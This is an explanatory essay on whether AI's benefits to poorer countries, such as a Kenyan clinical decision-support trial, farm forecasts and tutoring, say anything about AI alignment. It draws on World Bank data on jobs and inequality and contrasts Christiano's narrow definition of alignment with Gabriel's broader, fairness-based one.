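# The Global South and AI alignment: does it matter for safety who benefits from AI?

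## What links AI's benefits in poorer countries to AI alignment?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people want, or what is good for people. Development economists ask whether AI will make poor countries richer, healthier and better educated. Both subjects come up in a common dispute over whether AI's benefits in poor countries are a reason to be hopeful about AI as a whole. Some people think they are, and point to a clinic or a farm that AI has helped. Others welcome that help but reply that it does not show that anyone can control the far more capable systems that companies are trying to build.

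An optimist might point to a consultation in Nairobi. Vyonne Njeri is a clinical officer, which in Kenya means a practitioner with a three-year diploma who often sees patients without a doctor. She examined a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. She was using AI Consult, a program that sends a clinician's notes to GPT-4o, a language model from the American company OpenAI, and returns a green, yellow or red light. A yellow box advised her to check the boy's heart. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Njeri says that on any other day she would have sent the child home.

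Farming is another example. India sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers in 2025, at less than half a US cent per farmer, according to the Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025). The Associated Press' *AI chatbot helps Malawi farmers survive storms* begins with Alex Maere, a farmer in southern Malawi whom Cyclone Freddy left with 8 kilograms of corn instead of his usual 850.

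Stories like these prove little by themselves, but the Nairobi one has a randomized trial behind it. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Reviewers graded a sample of the notes and more often found the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. The trial did not clearly show that patients did better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, though the data were also compatible with odds 45% lower or 8% higher. The researchers concluded that any benefit is probably modest, but at 4 cents a patient, it might still be worth the money.

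Even if the trial had shown a large benefit, a sceptic could concede it without weakening their case. GPT-4o wrote advice, and the officers decided what to do with it. A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious warnings and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. But it considered the officers' decisions to follow or disregard the advice justified in only 284 cases. So the arrangement seems to have been safe mainly because the advice was usually sound and the model could do nothing except give it. Those conditions might not hold for a system that acts by itself for long periods on tasks its supervisors cannot check. We would expect a company's model to give helpful answers about fevers whether or not the company will be able to control its later, stronger models, so those answers are weak evidence about whether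 it will.

So AI's usefulness today does not show that people will be able to control it in the future. But people who bring up the clinic are often making a different point, which requires defining some terms.

### The terms of the dispute

The *Global South* is a political grouping of the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. Many writers prefer *Global Majority*. *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024) uses Global Majority for people and communities, including some in rich countries, and Global South for states and institutions. Okolo's *A new writing series* (2025) applies Global Majority to whole regions, including the Middle East, and her survey shows how little these places have in common on AI. The United Arab Emirates has put $500 million into AI and sponsors its own family of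 models, Falcon. India set up an AI Safety Institute in January 2025. No Caribbean country outside Latin America had published a national AI strategy when Okolo wrote. Malawi's government has invested in a farming chatbot, Ulangizi, but an agriculture ministry official explained in The Star's *How AI is helping some small-scale farmers weather a changing climate* (2025) that many of the communities that might use it lack smartphones and cannot afford internet access. A statement about what the Global South stands to gain, or can bargain with, may well be true of India but not of Malawi. For economic data, a safer term is *poorer countries*, meaning those that the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income, which leaves out the Emirates.

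*Alignment* has a narrow and a broad sense, and much of the dispute depends on which is meant. In the narrow sense, an AI system is aligned if it reliably tries to do what its developers or users intend. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose usage many others have adopted, described this on the interview podcast AXRP (2021) as meaning that "your AI is trying to do what you want it to do". Such a system can still make mistakes or serve selfish or cruel people, but it does not pursue other aims against the wishes of those it serves. In the broad sense, AI systems are aligned when they act in ways that are good for, or acceptable to, everyone they affect.

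Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides the problem in a similar way. The technical part is how to encode values or principles in a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do, which includes the difficult task of evaluating systems whose abilities exceed our own. The normative part is which values or principles to encode. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, add that most technical discussion imagines one person with one AI agent, and that researchers also need to think seriously about whole societies.

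The meaning of *safety* is also unsettled. In Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), a webinar with speakers from five regions, Craig Ramlal of the University of the West Indies wanted the term to include cultural sensitivity and socioeconomic impacts. Maia Levy Daniel, who spoke for Latin America, doubted that Spanish has a perfect translation of "AI safety".

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it refers to change. For example, OpenAI reported in its own account of the Nairobi project that its later model o3 scored twice as high as GPT-4o on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, or of humans permanently losing control to AI. *Benefit sharing* means deliberately passing AI's gains to people or countries that would not otherwise get them, through access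 to models, computing power, money or training. Because it has to be deliberate, the term excludes a cheap product that happens to sell well in Kenya.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who cites the clinic as a reason for optimism about alignment may be making a conceptual claim, a causal claim or a weighing claim, and each needs a different kind of support.

The **conceptual claim** is that alignment includes fair distribution, so an AI that enriched a few people and passed over everyone else would not count as aligned, however obedient it was. This is false if alignment means only that a system reliably does what its developers intend, since they may intend to keep all the proceeds. Defenders of the claim therefore have to show that a broader sense of alignment, in which AI must be acceptable to everyone, is the one that matters, and that being acceptable to everyone requires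 sharing the gains as well as doing nobody harm. Gabriel gives them some support with a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose principles for AI without knowing their own wealth, position or beliefs. He thinks they would probably want AI to be safe, and suggests more tentatively that they might oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose.

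*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) makes a moral argument that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. Even if that argument succeeds, it doesn't establish that somebody ought to control the risks, which the paper rightly treats as a separate claim. If fairness is part of alignment, then alignment has one more condition to meet and is harder to achieve, which is if anything a reason for less optimism. A clinic in Nairobi that benefits from AI may be a sign that people are beginning to meet that condition, but it is no evidence that they are meeting the others.

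The **causal claim** is that the distribution of AI's benefits changes the chance that companies and governments develop AI safely. Establishing this would require naming the people whose behaviour changes, explaining how the benefits change it, and giving some reason to think they would otherwise have acted less safely. Treaty proposals come closest to doing this. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes offering resources and technology to states that are not at the forefront of AI, in exchange for joining an agreement whose main purpose is to reduce risk. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) makes a more ambitious proposal, combining a global moratorium with an international research body. Signatories share the benefits of the research, partly so that the moratorium holds in practice. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests, speculatively, that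 legitimate access to powerful AI might ease competition between states.

The treaty schemes link benefits to safety through a bargain. Penda Health, which runs the Kenyan clinics, built AI Consult itself, and OpenAI describes its own part as a partnership to study the tool. The tool came with no such bargain, so its success or failure doesn't test those schemes. Grace Chege, a research scholar at the ILINA Program, which trains AI safety researchers in Africa, described a way to link benefits and safety without a treaty. She told the Brookings webinar that releasing models openly lets Africans build local tools with them and also lets more people scrutinize the models and hold their developers to account.

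Sharing AI's benefits could also speed up the race to develop AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* includes a suggestion by Claire Dennis and others that benefit sharing may appeal to leading AI states because it could increase their share of the global market. The extra revenue may then fund a faster race. The direction of the effect is an empirical question, which the claim that fairness is essential to alignment doesn't answer. Someone could accept that claim and doubt that fairness makes any developer more careful, or regard alignment as purely technical and still think that sharing the benefits is the best way to give technical researchers more time.

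The **weighing claim** is that gains to the poor should be weighed against the risks when we judge whether to build more capable AI. It doesn't change what alignment means or how likely disaster is. The claim is hard to deny in principle, since a verdict on AI that ignored benefits such as a doctor now treating a child's heart defect would be incomplete. But the relevant gains are only those that poor people would get from more capable systems and would miss, or get much later, if companies slowed down. Benefits that existing models already provide don't count, because nobody has to build anything more dangerous to keep them.

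Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist and a leading development optimist, said when introducing the *World Development Report 2026* that developing economies "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI (World Bank, *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth*, 2026). If he is right, these economies can get much of the gain without further advances at the frontier, so that gain adds little to the case for taking frontier risks. This argument has limits, because Njeri's tool depends on a large model that somebody else runs in a big data centre, and better models may bring benefits that small tools cannot. But anyone defending the weighing claim has to estimate that extra benefit, and the clinic example doesn't provide an estimate.

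A defender of the weighing claim also cannot assume that AI will benefit poorer countries overall. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote a warning from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI threatens to reverse what developing countries have gained from joining the world economy. The defender also needs estimates of the risk of catastrophe and of how much a delay would lower it, and must count the harm a catastrophe would do to poorer countries too. The result is a judgement about what to do, so someone could accept the weighing claim entirely, conclude that the world should press on, and remain just as pessimistic about alignment.

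### Who finds the benefits reassuring

Development optimists such as Gill call AI a lifeline for poorer countries, provided their governments quickly supply the electricity, connectivity and skills it requires. Developers who promise benefit for all, such as OpenAI, see projects like the one in Nairobi as steps towards closing the gap between what their models can do and how people use them. Researchers of catastrophic risk, such as Christiano, fear systems whose goals conflict with humanity's, and the clinic gives them no reason to worry less. Global South researchers concerned about control, such as Chege, want to prevent harm from frontier AI and are uneasy that foreign companies alone decide which models Africans may examine. Critics such as Ben Kereopa-Yorke, who spoke for Oceania at the Brookings webinar, expect extraction. He described an industry that drains the region's water and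 power and treats its peoples as a source of material.

Gill and Christiano could both be right, since Gill is talking about what AI can do for a district hospital and Christiano about whether a future system will try to do what we want. Gill and Kereopa-Yorke disagree about who ends up with the gains, and evidence on incomes, services and contracts could settle some of that disagreement. Anthony and colleagues take a position between those two. They cite a report that AI tools for spotting pests have saved smallholders in Tanzania $100 million, but they also trace the main AI risks in the Global South to old patterns of extraction, exclusion and marginalization. The question of who benefits also dominated a 2025 conference on AI in Africa, according to Global Voices' *The AI divide*.

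The Global South has no single view on the control problem either. At one webinar, Chege defined AI safety as work to prevent harm from frontier systems, including present risks that could grow with them, while Kereopa-Yorke dismissed the AI safety movement's interest in future systems as "technological theology". Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy took neither position. He expects frontier AI to strengthen the criminal networks that run scam centres in countries such as Myanmar and Cambodia, which already cost Americans billions of dollars a year. He therefore wants rich countries and AI companies to share specialized models and computing credit with Southeast Asia so that people there can defend themselves. He explains how sharing AI could reduce harm, but the danger he addresses is criminals using AI, and a system that its own makers cannot control would require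 a different response.

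## What is AI doing for poorer economies, and what would more capable AI do?

Most of the evidence on who gains from AI in poorer countries concerns systems that help people with particular tasks or take over a few kinds of office work. Language models cannot do manual work such as weeding a field, so they pose fairly little threat to an economy where most people do that kind of work. The same economy could be very vulnerable if machines became able to do manual work too.

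### Which jobs today's AI could do

Economists usually start by estimating *exposure*, the share of jobs with tasks that AI could do or help with. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, could automate 4.5% of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income countries. It could also make workers meaningfully more productive in another 16.2% of jobs in poorer countries, close to the 18.7% in rich ones. Poorer countries therefore have about 3.6 jobs that AI might improve for each job it might automate, compared with about 1.3 in rich countries.

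*Disruption without Dividend?*, a background study by Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), shows the method behind such figures. It uses an index that the International Labour Organization built with Poland's National Research Institute. The index scores how feasible it would be for generative AI to automate each of nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations, based on a survey of 1,640 workers, expert judgement and the output of AI models. Each occupation then gets an average task score and a standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. If nearly all of a clerk's tasks score high, the average is high and the deviation small, and AI could plausibly take over the whole job. An occupation with a middling average and a large deviation mixes tasks that AI does well with tasks that still need a person, so AI is more likely to help the worker. A country's exposure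 is the share of its workers who hold each type of job.

This procedure assumes that an accountant in Malawi does the same tasks as an accountant in Poland. Gmyrek and colleagues checked that assumption against skills surveys from 46 countries and found that workers in developing countries do substantially fewer non-routine analytical tasks, even in occupations classed as highly exposed. Generative AI mainly affects those tasks, so the usual figures probably overstate both how much it threatens these workers and how much it could help them. The World Bank adds that exposure doesn't measure actual use, that the task descriptions stay fixed while AI improves, and that the scores leave out any new jobs AI creates.

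Unequal internet access makes the comparison less reassuring for poorer countries. Gmyrek and colleagues found that people in jobs AI could automate usually work online already, even in low-income countries, so their employers could replace them quite quickly. Many of the workers whom AI could help lack an adequate connection. Gmyrek and colleagues had earlier estimated that in Latin America and the Caribbean, nearly half of the jobs that stood to benefit from AI could not, because the workers lacked basic digital technology. Many countries are therefore far from realizing the gains possible in the 16.2% of jobs that AI could help, while little prevents the automation of the 4.5%. Poorer countries may face disruption before their productivity rises.

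The threatened jobs also matter more than most, because office work makes up a disproportionate share of the good jobs in poor countries, and clerical posts once brought many women into paid work in today's rich countries. In Kenya, finance, professional services and information technology supplied 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019, according to the World Bank. So far the losses look limited. In a study of job advertisements in 84 economies, postings for work that AI can easily replace fell after ChatGPT's release in the richer half of the sample, while the effect in the other half was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In South Asia, however, generative AI seems to have cut monthly listings by about 20% in the white-collar occupations where it can most easily replace people.

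### Small AI and the barriers to it

Gill's claim that developing economies do not need large models relies on *small AI*, the World Bank's name for low-cost tools that suit local needs and work on basic devices. Some of these tools use a small model. A model with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the stored numbers that hold what it has learned, can run on a phone without an internet connection. Nuru, an app that diagnoses crop disease from a photograph of a leaf, works this way and has proved more accurate than agricultural extension officers, who visit farms to give advice. Other tools use a large model in a data centre, and only the user's device is basic. Ask Viamo Anything, for example, answers spoken questions over an ordinary phone call, which suits people who cannot read.

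If companies stopped training stronger models, poorer countries could keep both tools and would still have plenty of AI to adapt. But developers usually make small models by adapting larger ones, so a halt would probably slow the supply of better tools some years later. In 2022 the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters. By 2024 the smallest had 3.8 billion, few enough for a phone, and the price of output at that level had fallen from about $20 to a few cents. Anyone who weighs the gains of the poor against the risks of frontier AI should count a delay in such improvements as a harm of a halt.

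Many people cannot use even the existing AI tools. About 2.2 billion people are offline. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 32% of rural schools lack regular electricity and 68% lack a consistent internet connection. Across the region, 89% of ten-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text. Even where there is a signal, data may cost too much. According to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, many households in low-income countries have to choose between a 5-gigabyte data package and spending on health care, education or clothing.

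These obstacles are reflected in how many people use AI. In April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones. The World Bank calculates that an internet user in a high-income country is 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, although jobs in rich countries are only about three times as exposed to AI. Differences in the kinds of work people do therefore explain only a small part of the gap. The gap between firms is smaller. In a 2026 survey of formal businesses with at least five workers, 20% of those in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand had recently used a chatbot, compared with 34% in the United States. Even among Nigerian firms that keep their records mainly by hand, 21% used AI in some form. The relative gap is wider for more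 demanding uses, such as automating a whole sequence of tasks, which 10% of firms in the six poorer countries had tried, compared with 24% of American firms.

Companies may also not offer cheap tools, because the people the tools would help cannot pay enough to cover the cost of making them. Models adapted to languages with little digital text are a common example, so the World Bank wants governments to open their data, provide computing power and buy tools that work offline. These steps require competent institutions, and the countries with the most to gain seem the least prepared. By mid-2026 more than 80 countries had published AI strategies, but Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries among them. The World Bank warns that without deliberate action AI could widen gaps between countries and increase inequality within them.

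### What field studies have found

Before Agweyu and colleagues' trial of AI Consult, a larger study tested the tool at the same Kenyan clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool, which ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of the AI group's patients said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Several of the researchers work for Penda Health or OpenAI, which both have an interest in the result, but the later trial also found better clinical decisions and no clear improvement in patients' health.

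The history of AI Consult suggests what a more capable model would add. Penda's first version, in 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda then rebuilt it to run in the background, and it reduced errors more once managers actively encouraged clinicians to use it. Penda also preferred fast answers to the extra accuracy of models that reason at length before replying. Years earlier, it had introduced simple decision trees without AI, alongside other efforts to improve quality, and adherence to clinical guidelines had risen from 40% to over 90% within twelve months. Korom and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in health AI is now putting models into practice rather than the models themselves. If that is right, a stronger model would do less for a typical clinic than good software and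 training, and a clinic that keeps paper records would gain nothing from either version of AI Consult.

Another Kenyan experiment gave small business owners an AI mentor on WhatsApp for advice on things like stock, customers and marketing. Businesses that had been doing well improved, while those that had been doing badly got worse. The World Bank attributes this to how the owners used the advice. Stronger owners questioned the mentor until it gave them suggestions that suited their business, while weaker ones tended to follow generic tips even when they did not fit. In studies of office workers, AI often helps the less skilled catch up, but the Kenyan owners had no supervisor to check the advice. A more capable model might ask better questions and so depend less on the owner's judgement, but the experiment could not test that.

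Rori is a mathematics tutor that works by text message on basic phones. In a randomized trial in Ghana that Henkel and others published in 2024, two half-hour sessions a week for eight months raised children's scores by roughly a year's worth of learning, at a running cost of about $5 a student. This is one of the most encouraging results in the World Bank's collection. However, Rori relies on scripted lessons, so some of the gain may come from regular practice rather than from a language model. A text-based tutor is also of little use to children who cannot yet read.

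PROMPTS, a Kenyan service for pregnant women and new mothers, answers questions by text message. In a randomized trial across 40 health facilities, women with access to it learned more about their health and sought care more often than women without it. Over 3 million people have since enrolled. The service now uses an open Swahili model adapted from one Meta released. Women in the trial may well have used an earlier version, because the trial followed them through pregnancy and after birth and was published in early 2025.

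Some of the most useful AI systems in poorer countries are models trained to predict one thing, such as the monsoon, rather than chatbots. India's monsoon forecasts show that predictions can be distributed cheaply, but the number of farmers who received them does not measure how many benefited. In the state of Telangana, AI-generated forecasts did help farmers make better decisions about production and investment. These farmers had relied little on information from the government or its advisers, so the gains went to people whom existing services were failing. Most of the AI that governments in lower-income countries buy for their own offices is also predictive, and it is not obvious that these systems need progress towards general-purpose AI.

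AI tools can also perform poorly when they are used in a new place. A British model for identifying patients likely to have COVID-19 was much less accurate on data from Viet Nam, where the patients were different. A program that screens for diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of nurses' photographs because the lighting in the clinics differed from the lighting in its training images. In Nigeria, an AI tool recommended more laboratory tests than local conditions warranted. In Bangladesh, a system that used mobile phone records to find poor households for cash payments was less accurate than the older methods it might have replaced, and a mistake means a poor family goes without the money.

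Success stories probably overstate how well the average tool works, because they are more likely to come from well-run organizations that could afford a study. Only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. The World Bank is optimistic about AI but concedes that firm evidence of faster growth, better jobs or better services on a large scale is hard to find. Still, the studies support a modest version of Gill's view, that existing AI can help some poor people a good deal at very low cost.

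### Will poorer countries catch up or fall behind?

A country can gain from AI and still fall further behind if others gain more. The World Bank expects AI to raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in developing ones if adoption rates and the mix of jobs stay as they are today. It attributes about two-thirds of the difference to wider use of AI in rich countries.

In its most optimistic growth scenario, AI raises potential growth, the rate an economy can sustain, from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies during the 2020s, and from 4.1% to 4.9% in emerging and developing ones. Both groups grow faster, but the poorer group's lead in growth shrinks from 2.9 to 1.3 percentage points. If those rates lasted, a typical poorer economy would need about 56 years to double in size relative to the rich ones, instead of about 25. People who care mainly about absolute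 poverty would welcome this scenario, but those who worry about unequal power between countries might not.

Estimates of how much AI will raise productivity are very uncertain. In one cited by the World Bank, the economist Daron Acemoglu puts the total gain in the United States over ten years at only 0.66%. Other economists use a similar method with more optimistic assumptions and find much larger gains. These calculations multiply the gain on each task by the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects. They suit a technology that speeds up particular jobs, but are of little use for one that carries out research by itself or replaces workers entirely.

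The World Bank also projects AI exposure and adoption to 2035. In its moderate scenario, 2.5% of the remaining unexposed occupations become exposed each year, and 25% of employment in poorer countries is exposed by 2035. In its advanced scenario, the yearly figure is 10% because AI spreads to routine manual work. Three-quarters of occupations and more than half of employment in poorer countries are exposed by 2035 in that scenario. In the baseline case, the gap between rich and poorer countries in the share of people using AI nearly doubles, from 24 to 46 percentage points. The World Bank therefore thinks AI will very probably increase inequality between countries.

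The World Bank concludes from the same projections that adoption matters more than technical progress, since fast progress multiplies exposure by four and fast adoption multiplies use by twenty. If so, poorer countries have more to gain from power lines and training than from the next frontier model. But the comparison is not quite fair. Use starts from such a low base that even a moderate level in 2035 is an enormous multiple of it, and the scenario assumes that poorer countries will catch up with rich ones in adoption by 2055. Exposure and use also measure different things, so comparing their growth doesn't show whether it would be a larger change for everybody to use today's chatbots or for machines to be able to do half of all jobs. The World Bank also notes that geopolitical and safety risks could affect jobs and productivity more than the technology does.

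### If AI could do most work

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, whose warning Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote, explained their reasons for it in 2021, starting with exports. For half a century, many of these countries have grown by selling low-wage labor to foreign companies, first in factories and later in offices as well. The companies buy it because it is the cheapest way to get a shirt sewn or a customer's question answered. If a machine can do the work for less, they have little reason to produce there.

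An AI system costs a great deal to develop and very little to copy, so a few companies may end up serving the whole world. Income that used to go to workers in many countries would then go to the owners of those companies, most of whom live in rich countries. Korinek and Stiglitz add that the new technologies may reduce the need for natural resources, which would hurt countries that depend on exporting raw materials.

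When automation puts people out of work but the winners live in the same country, the government can tax the winners to compensate the losers. A government whose citizens lose their jobs to foreign-owned AI can tax few of the winners. It could put a sales tax on imported AI services, but its own consumers would probably pay much of it. A technology that makes the world richer overall can therefore leave an entire country poorer. Korinek and Stiglitz do not think this outcome is inevitable, and they propose domestic policies and changes to international rules that would spread the gains.

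An example with invented figures shows how this works. Suppose an hour of call-centre work costs $20 in a rich country, $4 offshore and $2 when done by AI. For simplicity, the worker receives the whole price. The rich-country worker can find another job at $15 an hour, the offshore worker's next-best job pays $1.50, and running the AI costs its owner 50 cents.

| Gain or loss per hour | When the work moves offshore ($20 to $4) | When AI takes it over ($4 to $2) |
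|---|---|---|
| Company that buys the work, and its customers | +$16.00 | +$2.00 |
| Rich-country worker | −$5.00 | no change |
| Offshore worker | +$2.50 | −$2.50 |
| Owner of the AI | no change | +$1.50 |
| World as a whole | +$13.50 | +$1.00 |

Offshoring hurts the worker in the rich country, but the company that saves $16 is in the same country, so its government could take $5 of the saving and fully compensate the worker. Governments often fail to do this. The offshore worker also gains. When AI replaces the offshore worker, the winners gain $3.50 in total and the worker loses $2.50. The winners could compensate the worker and keep some of their gain, but they live under a different government from the worker. The offshore country also loses $4 of export earnings for every hour of work replaced, along with any tax it collected on those earnings.

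The example works only if the AI's owner can charge $2 for something that costs 50 cents to provide. If competition pushed the price down to cost, the owner's profit would disappear and buyers everywhere, including in the offshore country, would save another $1.50. The evidence on competition is mixed. Prices for a given level of ability have fallen very fast, and anyone can download and modify capable models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. But the World Bank reports that the share of notable new models that are open has been declining since 2020. It also expects five American companies to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which is more than Argentina's yearly output.

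There are only early signs of the process that Korinek and Stiglitz describe. One large freelancing platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. Other studies find no measurable effect, or find that AI increases demand for offshore workers by making them more productive. In the Philippines, call centres and similar services still employ about 1.3 million people. As for profits, a European study found that each doubling of a region's AI innovation may reduce labour's share of income by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, from an average of 52%. This effect is small, and it was measured in a rich region with AI that still needs a great deal of human help.

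Some poorer countries do own part of the industry. Low- and middle-income countries supply at least a third of the world's exports of goods used in AI systems, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand. China also has leading AI companies, whose profits it can tax. A country like Malawi has neither the factories nor the companies, so Korinek and Stiglitz's argument fits it much better than it fits Malaysia.

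#### What happens to catch-up growth

Poorer countries have often grown faster than rich ones partly because capital (machines, buildings and equipment) is scarce in them. Where a hundred workers share one sewing machine, a second adds a great deal to output. This gives investors a reason to put capital where labour is plentiful, and the workers' wages rise as it arrives, because people are needed to operate the machines.

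If machines could run themselves, a new machine might produce as much in Ethiopia as in Texas. Investors would then choose places with cheap electricity, secure property and good connections, and a large workforce would not attract them. Growth would come mainly from owning capital and reinvesting the returns, and rich countries start with far more capital. The World Bank makes a weaker version of this argument. It expects AI to shift comparative advantage towards economies with abundant capital and to make it harder for some countries to use cheap labour to create manufacturing jobs. A country whose labour lost its value would also lose bargaining power.

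Poorer countries might still catch up by hosting automated factories. If energy became the scarce input, a country with strong sunshine and empty land could attract these factories and charge them rent or tax them. Wages go directly to workers, but this income would reach ordinary people only if their government collected it and spent it well. Countries that depend on oil or minerals have often done this badly.

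#### What cheaper goods and expertise could offset

The best reply to Korinek and Stiglitz is that people in poor countries are consumers as well as workers. AI that can do most work should make many goods cheaper, and it could provide expertise that most people there cannot now afford. Suppose a farmer would pay up to $4.50 for an hour of good advice, but no local expert will come for that. If she can buy the hour from an AI service for $2, she is $2.50 better off, which is the amount the call-centre worker lost. On these invented figures, the country breaks even if it buys one new hour of advice for each hour of exported work it loses.

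For the Philippines, 1.3 million workers at 2,000 hours a year come to 2.6 billion hours, or roughly 23 hours of new advice a year for every Filipino. People might easily use that much if the advice were good, and a single correct diagnosis can be worth far more than $4.50. A country therefore need not lose overall when AI takes over its export work.

But the farmer can pay $2 only if she still has an income. In the example, the offshore worker falls back on a job at $1.50 an hour, which exists because AI has not taken it. If AI could do most work, it could do that job too, and wages might fall faster than prices. Food, housing and land would not necessarily become as cheap as advice, since they depend on things that AI cannot copy. The optimistic case would then depend on people having income from something other than work, such as shares in AI companies or government transfers, and most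 poor people now have little or none of either. Until AI can do most work, more capable AI might benefit poor countries more than today's does, because people would still earn wages and could buy better expertise with them. After that, the benefits may not keep growing in step with AI's abilities.

### Why low exposure today says little about later systems

The figure of 4.5% of jobs describes what generative AI can do with the tasks people do now. A farm labourer counts as unexposed because no machine yet does the work cheaply enough, and that could change even if nothing changes in the labourer's own country. In the World Bank's advanced scenario, AI spreads to manual work and exposes more than half of employment in poorer countries within a decade. Exposure means only that AI could do or assist the tasks. The scenario does not estimate job losses, or what would happen to wages if most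 of the exposed workers lost their jobs.

Low wages would offer some protection against automation. A machine that costs $2 an hour is cheaper than a call-centre worker paid $4, but not a field hand paid $1.50, so the poorest workers may be among the last to be replaced. At 50 cents an hour, the machine would be cheaper than both. Field hands who lost their jobs would have little to fall back on, because social insurance covers few people in most developing countries. Even before machines replaced them, their wages could fall if former office workers competed for the remaining manual jobs.

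Exposure is an equally poor guide to AI's benefits. A herder whose job AI cannot affect may live longer because an AI system helped to find a malaria vaccine, but the index would show no effect on her.

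## Can AI count as aligned if only a few people gain from it?

Suppose that, as Korinek and Stiglitz fear, AI does most of the world's work, the income goes to the owners of a few companies, and the systems do exactly what those owners want. Some people would say that alignment had succeeded and politics had failed. Others would say that such AI was never aligned. They disagree partly about what the word "aligned" means, but their reasons for using it differently matter more than the word itself.

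### Why some researchers keep the definition narrow

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, illustrates the narrow sense of alignment with a system that buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. He counts the system as aligned because it was trying to please the operator. Better information would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

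Christiano knows that his definition leaves a lot out. He thinks a broader one would be defensible, but he likes it less because it would include many problems that seem to him much less urgent and that probably need quite different techniques. He has no strong view about which problem should be called "alignment", as long as this one has its own name. He is proposing a way to divide up the work, not claiming that fair distribution is unimportant. Someone who can find out what a neural network is trying to do probably can't design a tax treaty, and their research shouldn't have to wait until one exists.

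Christiano's claim about urgency is open to dispute. If AI could quickly concentrate wealth and power in ways that are hard to undo, deciding who benefits may be as urgent as getting the systems to obey. But his other reason would still hold, because equally urgent problems can need different people to solve them.

### Why Gabriel wants a broader one

Gabriel reaches the broad sense of alignment by considering what an AI system could align with and finding problems with most of the options. A system that took instructions literally could give its user what they asked for but not what they wanted, as happened to King Midas. A system that followed people's intentions would do better, but people sometimes intend to harm themselves or others.

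A system could also infer what people want from the choices they make, which might be especially bad for the poor. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had hard lives and few opportunities may reconcile themselves to having little. If a woman had never been able to afford a doctor, an AI system that studied her choices might conclude that she doesn't much want one. Serving her real interests would avoid this mistake. But people's interests conflict, so deciding between them requires principles. Gabriel concludes that AI should follow moral principles that people with very different beliefs could regard as fair.

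Those principles might include a requirement about how AI's benefits are distributed. Gabriel says that if people in Rawls's thought experiment rejected large gaps between AI's winners and losers, a strong version of their principle would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the worst off. Under this version, the most demanding form of the conceptual claim, no AI would count as value-aligned until it had benefited the world's poorest people.

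Gabriel offers this idea tentatively, and his other methods for finding fair principles give it less support. One is to look for principles, such as human rights, that people across the world already accept for their own reasons. Rights against violence have wide support, but rights to goods and services have much less, so AI could perhaps meet this standard by harming nobody, without giving anybody a share. Codes of AI ethics don't settle whether the gains must be shared either. A 2019 review of 84 codes found broad support for "justice and fairness" but little agreement about what it meant. Some people apply fairness only to procedures, while others also consider who gains and who loses. Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were under-represented among the codes, so people in these regions, who have the most reason to ask for a share, had little part in writing them.

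Gabriel's remaining method is to combine people's views, for instance by voting. The outcome would depend heavily on who could vote. Most of the world's adults live in poorer countries and might well vote to share AI's benefits, but a body in which rich states had most of the votes might not.

A more basic difficulty is that principles of fair distribution seem to suit economies better than software. Imagine two copies of the same model that give identical answers. A fund that pays an equal dividend to everyone in the world owns one copy, and a single family owns the other. If alignment requires fair distribution, the fund's copy may be aligned while the family's is not, and the family could align its copy by giving away its shares, without anyone changing the model. Few people would call a tractor unjust because only rich farmers can buy it, and Rawls meant his principles of distribution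 for the main institutions of a society.

Gabriel says people would choose different principles for different forms of AI, just as they would for individuals, corporations and states. A duty to benefit the worst off seems to suit AI that runs hospitals and welfare systems better than it suits an app that identifies diseased leaves.

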